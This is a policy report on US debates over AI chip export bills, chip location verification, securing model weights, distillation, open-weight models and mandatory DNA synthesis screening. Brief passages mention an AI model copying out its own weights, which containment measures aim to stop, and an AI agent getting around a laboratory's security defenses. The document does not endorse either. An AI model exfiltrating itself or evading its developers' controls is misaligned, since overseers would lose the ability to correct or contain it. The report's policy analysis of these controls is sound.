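A sales ban doesn't help if buyers can smuggle the chips. FDD Action (2026) argued for the Chip Security Act in March, citing a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in May 2025. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published that August would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that permits location verification, using technology that is "feasible and appropriate". The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

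One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers from the server.

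If the server is in Singapore, a chip in a Malaysian data center just across the strait can easily answer within 10 milliseconds. A chip in China can't, however good its connection, because the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive early. Even with a radio link, in which signals travel about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometers away.

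The same test is nearly useless in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. A 10-millisecond answer there is consistent with a chip in Guangzhou. To rule China out, the answer would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time. Cables also take indirect routes, so the delay from a chip 400 kilometers away may be consistent with a distance of 1,000 kilometers. A late answer is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling, and a chip that doesn't answer at all may be broken, unplugged or smuggled into China. The method also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can have another computer near the server answer in the chip's place.

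Location verification doesn't show who is using the chip, either. A Chinese developer can rent time on a chip that has never left Malaysia, and the chip will pass every location check.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reported. The first objection was reasonable. The physics is simple, but someone also has to protect the keys, run the servers and follow up failures for hundreds of thousands of chips in other people's buildings. It became harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking might be infeasible on November 30, 2026, when it announced that it would require foreign neoclouds (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Still, tracking software from the company that sells the chips is a weaker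 safeguard than a test that the government can run itself.

The bill had also become less demanding by then. Eastland described it as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might be able to comply by counting its chips. It would then discover missing chips only at the next count, which would not show where they went.

Free traders have more reason to like this bill than the other two. The Senate version includes a finding that tracking could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. If BIS could tell whether chips had stayed in Malaysia, it would have less reason to limit how many Malaysia can buy.

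### Chipmaking tools and allies

China could also make more of its own chips, but it needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Export controls have kept the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. But Chinese factories have older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and can use them to make fairly good AI chips at a higher cost. Two of the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment are foreign companies, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

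Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The original version would have banned DUV exports to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States would have widened its Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims control over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. In effect, the United States would have restricted Dutch and Japanese companies if their own governments did not.

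In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican Pete Ricketts complained that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign competitors, which "puts American companies last". This trade argument is unusual for an export control, since the bill would help American firms by restricting those competitors. His Democratic co-sponsor, Andy Kim, talked about diplomacy and keeping the tools from adversaries.

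ASML has a lot to lose, having told investors to expect about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue from China. It won one concession, on maintaining restricted machines already in China, which need regular service. Early versions of the bill would have stopped ASML's staff from doing this work, but by December, Eastland reported, the bill only required American permission for it. How much this weakens the bill depends on how often BIS grants permission.

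### Mast against Sacks

The first public fight over the AI OVERWATCH Act was within the right in January 2026, and had little to do with free trade. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, urged Republicans to "kill the bill" because it would take control of chip exports from the president. Newsmax reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post making a similar accusation. Mast called the criticism "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points" and told Sacks he was free to advise the president to sell H200s to China, but "I advise the opposite."

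Loomer warned that if Democrats won the House, their leader Hakeem Jeffries could use the bill to "greenlight" sales to China. The June text wouldn't allow that, because it lets Congress block a license but not grant one that BIS has refused. Democrats did win the House, but Jeffries spent November asking for the chip restrictions to stay in the defense bill.

Banks took more care not to offend the president, presenting the Senate version as writing Trump's own policy into law. He had some basis for this, since the bill's threshold of 21,000 for restricted chips matches the ceiling BIS set in its January rule on the H200. But the bill would prevent Trump from later changing that policy on his own.

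### Who signed the June letter

On June 17, 2026, 22 people asked congressional leaders to put five measures in the defense bill. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the three bills, along with one restricting China's access to American chips over the cloud and another penalizing Chinese companies that copy American models by querying them in bulk. The signers gave their affiliations for identification only and did not sign on behalf of their employers.

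| Type of affiliation | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy and national security | 15 | Alexandria Paolozzi Moore (FDD Action); Josh Birenbaum, Mark Montgomery, Leah Siskind and Craig Singleton (Foundation for Defense of Democracies); Michael Sobolik, Bill Drexel and David Feith (Hudson Institute); Carrie Filipetti (Vandenberg Coalition); Liza Tobin (Jamestown Foundation); Chris McGuire (Council on Foreign Relations); Scott Cooper (With Honor Action); James Mulvenon (Pamir Consulting); Divyansh Kaushik (American Policy Ventures); Josh Hodges (former adviser to the House speaker) |
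| Think tanks on the right that usually favor lighter regulation | 4 | Samuel Hammond and Daniel King (Foundation for American Innovation, or FAI); Dan Blumenthal (American Enterprise Institute); Autumn Dorsey (Heritage Foundation) |
| AI safety | 2 | Eric Gastfriend (Americans for Responsible Innovation); Brendan Steinhauser (The Alliance for Secure AI) |
| Economic nationalism | 1 | Jon Toomey (Coalition for a Prosperous America) |

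Most of the letter's signers are China hawks. The second row overstates the free-market presence, because Blumenthal works on Asian security and could as easily go in the first. The two FAI signers are the clearest evidence of overlap between the camps. They and Gastfriend asked for the same numbered bills, which is much more specific than praising "strong export controls".

All the stated reasons concern China. The signers wrote that China's military wants AI for drone warfare, countering missile defenses and psychological operations, and that America shouldn't export what adversaries could use "to kill Americans". Brad Carson of ARI had made a similar argument when Mast introduced his bill, calling advanced chips "the foundation on which advanced militaries are going to be built" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological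 Dominance*. That is a better safety argument than the one ARI had made for the GAIN AI Act, since a safety group can consistently want a hostile army to have less computing power. But neither Carson's statement nor the letter mentions AI that escapes its developers' control.

ARI continued to support the bills, and in July Rocco welcomed all three on its behalf in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The FAI signers had endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act five months after Sacks attacked it, so they were willing to disagree with a White House adviser. Opposing the administration itself would have been a harder test, but it had taken no public position on the bills.

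Nobody from Americans for Prosperity, Digital Liberty or the American Action Forum signed the letter, and none of the three appears to have announced a change of position during 2026. Nobody from the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute or the Abundance Institute signed it either. The market-leaning support came from people at organizations that had not joined the campaign against the GAIN AI Act, so the letter isn't evidence that free traders were changing their minds.

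### Licenses, smuggling and Nvidia in November

Lawmakers learned the scale of the approvals only on November 19, when Mast's committee released the licensing records for the nearly 880,000 approved chips. The records ran to May 11, six months earlier, and none of the chips had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues. Mast's bill would have required BIS to send each application to Congress a month before approving it.

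Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling of chips to China. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign buyers who need special licenses.

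On October 29, the Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset and that she was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations unfounded. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on November 12. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it.

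Sponsors of all three bills used the scandal to press for passage, some with better reason than others. Suspected smuggling through Singapore is a good reason to track chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Ricketts cited Megaspeed in urging passage of the MATCH Act. But that bill covers lithography machines, so it would not have affected a company accused of diverting finished chips.

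The bills had support in Congress before the scandal. The House committee had approved versions of all three, and the Senate had put them in its defense bill by the summer. Siding with Nvidia became politically riskier in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both called for chip restrictions in the final bill, shortly after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. When Huang told senators on December 3 that the best chips should go to American companies first, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would require that. Huang replied that he didn't know the bill's details.

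The White House also became more cooperative, adding language to the AI OVERWATCH Act to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in overseas data centers. The Commerce Department had already restricted some of that access in an interim rule on November 16.

### The people who enforce the rules

All of this would give BIS more to do. Its staff would have to write a justification for every chip license for China, vet companies that want "trusted" status, rule on requests to service lithography machines and find out why a chip in Johor has stopped responding. Better detection alone wouldn't have settled the Megaspeed case, because investigators had suspected the company long before November 2026. Someone still has to visit the warehouse, read the shipping records and bring charges that hold up.

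More BIS staff would also suit people who want narrow controls. If BIS can't tell which buyers are diverting chips, it is more likely to restrict whole countries, which hurts honest customers there. Americans for Prosperity and the American Action Forum both said they accepted controls aimed at clear threats, and BIS needs investigators to target controls that way.

Yet enforcement staff got much less attention than the bills. The White House came close to proposing more staff in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for more monitoring in countries where BIS had no officer. The June letter contains no request for money or staff. Its signers supported requiring companies to report possible diversion, which would give BIS more leads but no new staff to investigate them.

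### The defense bill on December 4

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to produce a single text, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed for the chip bills. He gave it on December 3, people familiar with the talks told Eastland.

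None of the three was law on December 4. Leaders still had to release the final text of the defense authorization bill, which they expected to do within days, and both chambers had to pass it. They were also considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for half a century, so it was likely to pass. The Trump administration had helped draft the bills in November but hadn't endorsed them.

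## Protecting model weights and AI laboratories from theft

Someone who stole an American model's weights could undo much of what the export bills are meant to achieve, because the thief would get a finished model without paying for the chips, electricity and research that went into it.

The developer also loses control over how a stolen copy behaves. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing. Market-oriented groups mostly stress the lost investment and safety-oriented groups the lost safeguards, but preventing theft avoids both losses, so the two camps have little reason to disagree about it.

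In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Andrew Lohn (2026) listed algorithms, unwritten know-how about training, and chips as possible targets for theft besides weights. Stolen weights lose value as newer models come out, while know-how helps a rival train the next one. Know-how is also harder to guard. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, notes that weights can be kept in one protected place, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

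### RAND's five levels

Most proposals for protecting model weights take their terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct routes of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

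| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels have no legal force, and AI companies don't usually say which one they meet. In the 2025 talk *Security*, given at an event run by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, the speaker could only estimate the companies' levels because they had published nothing about them. In a 2025 essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, wrote that Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 security for future models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures for those that made biological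 or chemical terrorism much more likely. Both companies may have promised more since.

Nevo also wrote that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model and still defend it against the most capable states. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argued in August 2026 that builders could address part of the problem by using proven technology to build a Level 5 center for running finished models.

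A model is easier to protect from theft when it is running than when it is being trained, because very little data has to leave the building. An outgoing link that carries 100 kilobytes a second can send more than 15,000 words of answers every second. If the model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief who took over the whole link would need nearly four months to send them out. Training is harder to protect because thousands of chips exchange data constantly, and the system keeps saving checkpoints, which are full copies of the unfinished model used to recover from a crash. Researchers also need to change the code and look at the results.

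### What each camp proposes

In an essay for IFP, Nevo proposes a "national AI security sprint" lasting two or three years. Government agencies would pay for research on tamper-resistant hardware, help companies screen staff, and build small pilot facilities before a full-scale Level 5 data center. The government would own the data center and run it with private partners, much as the Energy Department runs its national laboratories. It would cost tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, intelligence and military hackers would test the defenses of important AI systems by attacking them, sometimes with an insider's credentials.

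The case for spending public money rests on market failure. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign government tampers with its model, and it falls behind competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. A libertarian could accept both points and still object to the amount spent. Nevo left open whether the government should require companies to adopt the results, reward them for doing so or leave it voluntary.

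IFP's Arnab Datta chose the second of these in *Compute in America*. In his "special compute zones", the government would speed up energy permits for companies that met AI security standards. The bargain is attractive to developers because permits delay their data centers, and the government can grant permits without spending much. But a company that already had enough power would gain no incentive to meet the standards.

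The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) is a more technical study of centers that train frontier models. It considers threats from foreign states and insiders who might steal models or sabotage training. It finds that common security standards are designed for ordinary data centers, which concentrate their defenses on traffic entering and leaving. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside, and there is too much of it to inspect in the usual way. Existing standards also lack adequate guidance on protecting checkpoints. FAI recommends AI-specific supplements to existing federal standards but doesn't ask for a mandate.

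On the safety side, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, national security leaders and data center operators. The first version of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), is meant to be compatible with productive research, because engineers find ways around rules that stop them from working. Like FAI, the task force wants to keep hostile states out, but it also refers to the "containment" of frontier AI development. Some of the same equipment would serve both purposes, since a slow outgoing link makes it hard for either a spy or the model itself to copy the weights out.

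*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, a think tank that works on AI risk, also recommends that governments learn about security incidents at data centers, find out which components come from China, and move those supply chains elsewhere.

| Proposal | Who pays | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal sprint to Level 5 | Mostly the federal government | Undecided |
| Special compute zones | Companies | Only if they want faster permits |
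| AI supplements to federal standards | Companies, by implication | No |
| Level 5 task force standard | Companies that adopt it | No |

None of these proposals would by itself force a frontier developer to protect its weights. The safety proposal and FAI's are both voluntary, and IFP, a market-oriented group, wants the most public money. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argued that light-touch policy was inadequate against Chinese espionage. Market-oriented groups have accepted this argument for compulsion more readily for chips than for laboratories.

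In August 2026, the Institute for Progress gave its fullest account of why it wants model weights secured. It recommended that the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and CAISI agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. It listed this among measures to extend the American lead over China, and said a longer lead would give the country more time to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research, including loss of control. This reasoning is much closer to the safety camp's than anything in the joint letters on chips. But it depends on developers using the extra time to manage those risks, and a laboratory that no longer fears theft could speed up instead.

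### What became law

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains two sections on AI security. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a security policy for its own AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys, and then to add that framework to its procurement rules and its certification program for contractors. The framework is meant to bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

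Security therefore becomes a condition of selling to the Pentagon, and a company can avoid the requirement by not selling to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* nevertheless counts section 1513 as a win. Apollo Research, a safety organization that tests AI models, highlights the section's provisions on insider threats, tampering, continuous monitoring and incident reporting in *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025).

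Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a further step on September 29, 2026, with a bill that would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to disclose their security measures. The bill, S. 5601, would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that had either spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or used a model from a company that had. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that suppliers would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of weights, and recertify the report every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that posed an acute national security risk. The bill would not set a minimum level of security, and it was still in committee in October.

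The executive branch has preferred guidance. In the summer of 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on AI data center security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the draft to the AI Action Plan's request for high-security standards. NIST describes it as a study of threats and gaps with "basic recommendations". President Trump had signed an order in June telling agencies to work with companies on AI security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by crediting American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", which suggests that a compulsory standard for private laboratories was never likely.

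### Copying a model through its answers

A Level 5 data center doesn't stop customers from copying a model's abilities through distillation, because the weights never have to leave the servers. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a strong "teacher" model. To make a student good at programming, for example, a developer could collect a million programming problems, save the teacher's solutions and train the student to produce similar ones.

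AI companies routinely use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, with their own models, and some sell tools that let customers do it. The dispute is about competitors who do it without permission and hide who they are. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reported that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could match, so to detect the copying Anthropic would have to notice that thousands of unremarkable accounts were working together.

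A distilled copy of a model is less capable than a stolen one. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use in China, but that it can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for computing power. FDD Action (2026) called distillation a loophole in the chip controls. Reuters' evidence suggests the loophole is real but partial, because Chinese developers can save computing power by copying particular skills but still need chips to train the distilled model and serve customers.

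Congress and the White House responded in the same week of April 2026. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43 to 0. The bill would have the government assess such copying and publicly list the companies responsible, and it would allow sanctions against them. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the White House science office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns.

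Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) supported the bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually argues for lighter regulation of data and AI. She argued that competitors benefit from American research without paying for it, that China's military could use the copied abilities, and that the copies may lack the original's safeguards. The last is also the main reason AI safety organizations give.

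Maldonado also wanted the bill narrowed. Its definition of extraction relied heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, private contracts that the company can rewrite whenever it likes. An AI developer could therefore help decide which conduct exposes a foreign competitor to federal sanctions. She proposed punishing account fraud combined with systematic copying. She also wanted the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, and asked for legal protection for open-source developers and security researchers.

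Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute came to much the same view in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). He argued that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since anyone who can read a model's answers can train on them, and that it would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other developer. He also thought that Washington overrated distillation. Because Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own, he expected that stopping distillation would slow them but not stop them.

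By contrast, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) asked the White House to link distillation to chip policy and add ways to hold offenders accountable. None of the groups defends the fraud, but they disagree about how far to go against Chinese companies.

The administration threatened more punishment than it imposed. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model called Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. Chinese officials had told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, though they were open to acting on actual theft. Most of the action came from companies.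 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect copying by April, and Anthropic later changed its service to make its models' reasoning harder to extract.

In October two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed having NIST write voluntary standards against distillation. The Democrat, George Whitesides, gave a reason similar to IFP's, saying in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* that each month without theft gives more time to build safeguards.

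### Open weights

Kimi K3 was an open-weight model: Moonshot had published the weights for anyone to download. Publishing a model's weights leaves nothing to steal, and the developer loses control over safeguards just as it would in a theft. The argument for guarding weights because strangers might misuse them is therefore also an argument against publishing the most dangerous ones. Many market-oriented groups accept this argument for preventing theft but reject it for restricting publication.

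Supporting both open weights and protection against theft is consistent if the harm these groups have in mind is theft, because a developer that releases its weights does so by choice. Open weights let startups and universities build on a model without asking a large company for permission or paying it for each use. The Institute for Progress (2025) used the same submission to ask the government to support American open-source AI and secure data centers. Americans for Prosperity also praised the AI Action Plan's support for open-source AI.

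Some safety-oriented proposals would rule out open release of the most capable models without mentioning it. The Future of Life Institute wanted a mandatory off-switch on all advanced systems. A developer that had published its model's weights could not comply, because it can't switch off copies on other people's computers. During the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a middle position. It recommended collecting evidence on open models while keeping the option to restrict some future ones.

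Competition with China has made the disagreement harder to settle. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees cited an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

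The finding came from a company that competes with Zhipu, but the committees also noted that NIST had called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. Their first recommendation was to "Build the American Alternative". If that means an American open-weight model of equal ability, Americans would depend less on Chinese developers, but someone could strip the model's safeguards just as cheaply, giving criminals another capable model.

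The benefit of closing American weights depends on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent model. By the committees' figure, restricting a model like Mythos Preview would have delayed open access to its capabilities by about five months. That is long enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws such a model finds, though defenders of open release can say it is too short to justify handing the market to Zhipu. The same delay would help much less against a model that made it easier to engineer a pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing software. A sensible limit might therefore depend on what a particular model can do, and someone would have to be able to test that before release.

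Congress has found it easier to restrict Chinese models. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would not restrict what American developers publish.

### Small firms and secrecy

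The cost of security favors large companies, which can afford counterintelligence teams that a startup with 30 employees can't. S. 5601 addresses this through its $100 million contract threshold, although the bill could still cover a smaller company that built its product on a frontier developer's model if its contracts were large enough. Under Section 1513, the burden on small companies depends more on how the Pentagon writes the rules. The section calls for weighing the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). FAI avoids most of the problem by limiting its study to centers that train frontier models, which small firms don't own.

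Both camps worry about secrecy, because tight security also restricts what outsiders can learn about a laboratory. An employee will find it harder to show a regulator a worrying test result if only vetted staff may enter the facility and the company records everything they open. Protecting know-how could also mean publishing less research. Under S. 5601, companies would report to the Pentagon, which would tell two congressional committees about acute risks, but the bill as described provides for no public reports. On the deregulatory side, FAI objected in 2025 to letting leading laboratories withhold relevant information from the government.

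IFP's August report recommended guidelines for protecting weights, and also recommended that Congress require transparency about the risks of automated AI research and protect whistleblowers. These recommendations are compatible if the law distinguishes weights and training methods, which a laboratory should keep secret, from test results and incidents, which it should disclose. Some information will fit both categories. For example, a report explaining how an AI agent got around a laboratory's defenses would help regulators as well as anyone planning to break in.

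## Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders

An AI model can describe a virus, but building one requires physical material, and laboratories commonly buy their DNA by mail. Synthesis screening checks these orders, regardless of whether the buyer learned from an AI model or a textbook. In June 2026 two market-oriented groups, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress (IFP), organized an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did executives of companies that would have to do the screening.

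### How companies check an order

A customer sends a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. A company that screens will first run the sequence through software that compares it with a list of sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also verifies who the customer is. If the software flags the order, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before agreeing to make anything, as Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains. (Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA company.)

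Suppose a university virologist orders a regulated virus's gene from a DNA synthesis company to test a vaccine. The company's screening software flags the order, a reviewer confirms that the virologist works in a laboratory permitted to handle that virus, and the DNA ships a few days late. If the same order came from someone with no laboratory and no explanation, the company would refuse it and might call the FBI.

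The screening software costs little, and several versions are free. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) says reviewers cost more because they need to be highly skilled. Rachel Hovde and Scott Weathers work for the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Anemone Franz is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

Many companies already screen orders voluntarily. In 2009 some of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have most of the world's commercial capacity and follow a common protocol. But Hovde and colleagues report that experts estimate 20 percent of orders still go unscreened. Screening the other 80 percent gives less protection than it sounds, because a buyer with something to hide can choose a company that doesn't screen. Screening also delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer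 away, and Gammack points out that a competitor who skips it may get the sale.

### Rules for buyers with federal money

The federal government has mostly tried to close this gap through conditions on research funding. Its 2010 screening guidance was voluntary, but in April 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework that tied federal life-science funding to screening. Funded researchers had to buy from suppliers that screened orders and vouched for their own compliance, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

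In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. His order also called for enforcement and a strategy to reach laboratories without federal funding. The White House missed its own deadline by 15 months. During the delay, Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA companies and their customers, nearly all of whom said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. A stricter federal standard, due to start on October 13, 2026, would add to the problem by requiring companies to flag sequences based on what they do as well as what they resemble. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised.

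The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarized it a week later. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers rather than rely on their assurances.

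The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Except during limited offline use, the machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

These requirements bind only federal grantees. A supplier that sells to both grantees and private buyers may decide to screen them all, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start. A later administration can also rewrite the policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress to put the funding rule into law to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations".

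One bill in Congress would support DNA screening without imposing any requirements on sellers. The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) would have NIST study how to make screening more accurate and convene companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices. It authorizes $5 million a year for five years. Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House passed it on July 20, 2026. Republicans on the House Science Committee promoted it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

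### What S. 3741 would require

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a compulsory alternative on January 29, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would regulate any company that makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, and any company that sells them synthesis machines.

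The Commerce Department would have one year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years after that. It would keep the list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones. Companies would have to check orders against the list and verify their customers' identities. They would also need a way to report worrying orders without exposing customers' private data, so that someone could notice a pattern across several companies.

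Auditors would check whether a company had properly screened its orders and customers. The bill also calls for adversarial tests at random intervals, in which testers might pose as a customer and place an order the company should refuse. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that it could lose its certification, and the Attorney General could sue. A court could order the company to comply or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organization. The text is unclear about whether those limits apply per violation or per case. For a large supplier, the greater threat might be losing its federally funded customers, because the bill would forbid them to buy from noncompliant companies.

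Several clauses would appeal to people who dislike regulation. Companies could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and Commerce would have to exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The White House science office would have 90 days to find overlaps among the agencies that oversee biological research and plan how to remove them. Cotton complained that biotechnology is "hamstrung by outdated federal policies", according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026).

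The bill would also create a "biotechnology governance sandbox" at NIST, where companies and outside experts would test biosecurity tools and different ways of governing biotechnology. Regulatory sandboxes usually give companies temporary relief from some rules while officials observe the results, but this bill has no clause that would excuse participants from screening.

| Measure | Whom it binds | How the government checks | Worst penalty | Status |
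|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Suppliers vouch for themselves | Loss of funding | Replaced in November 2026 |
| November 2026 policy | The same buyers | NIST tests software and suppliers | Up to five years without federal funding | Full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Companies selling to US customers | Audits and adversarial tests | Damages of up to $750,000, or a court order | Not law by mid-November 2026 |
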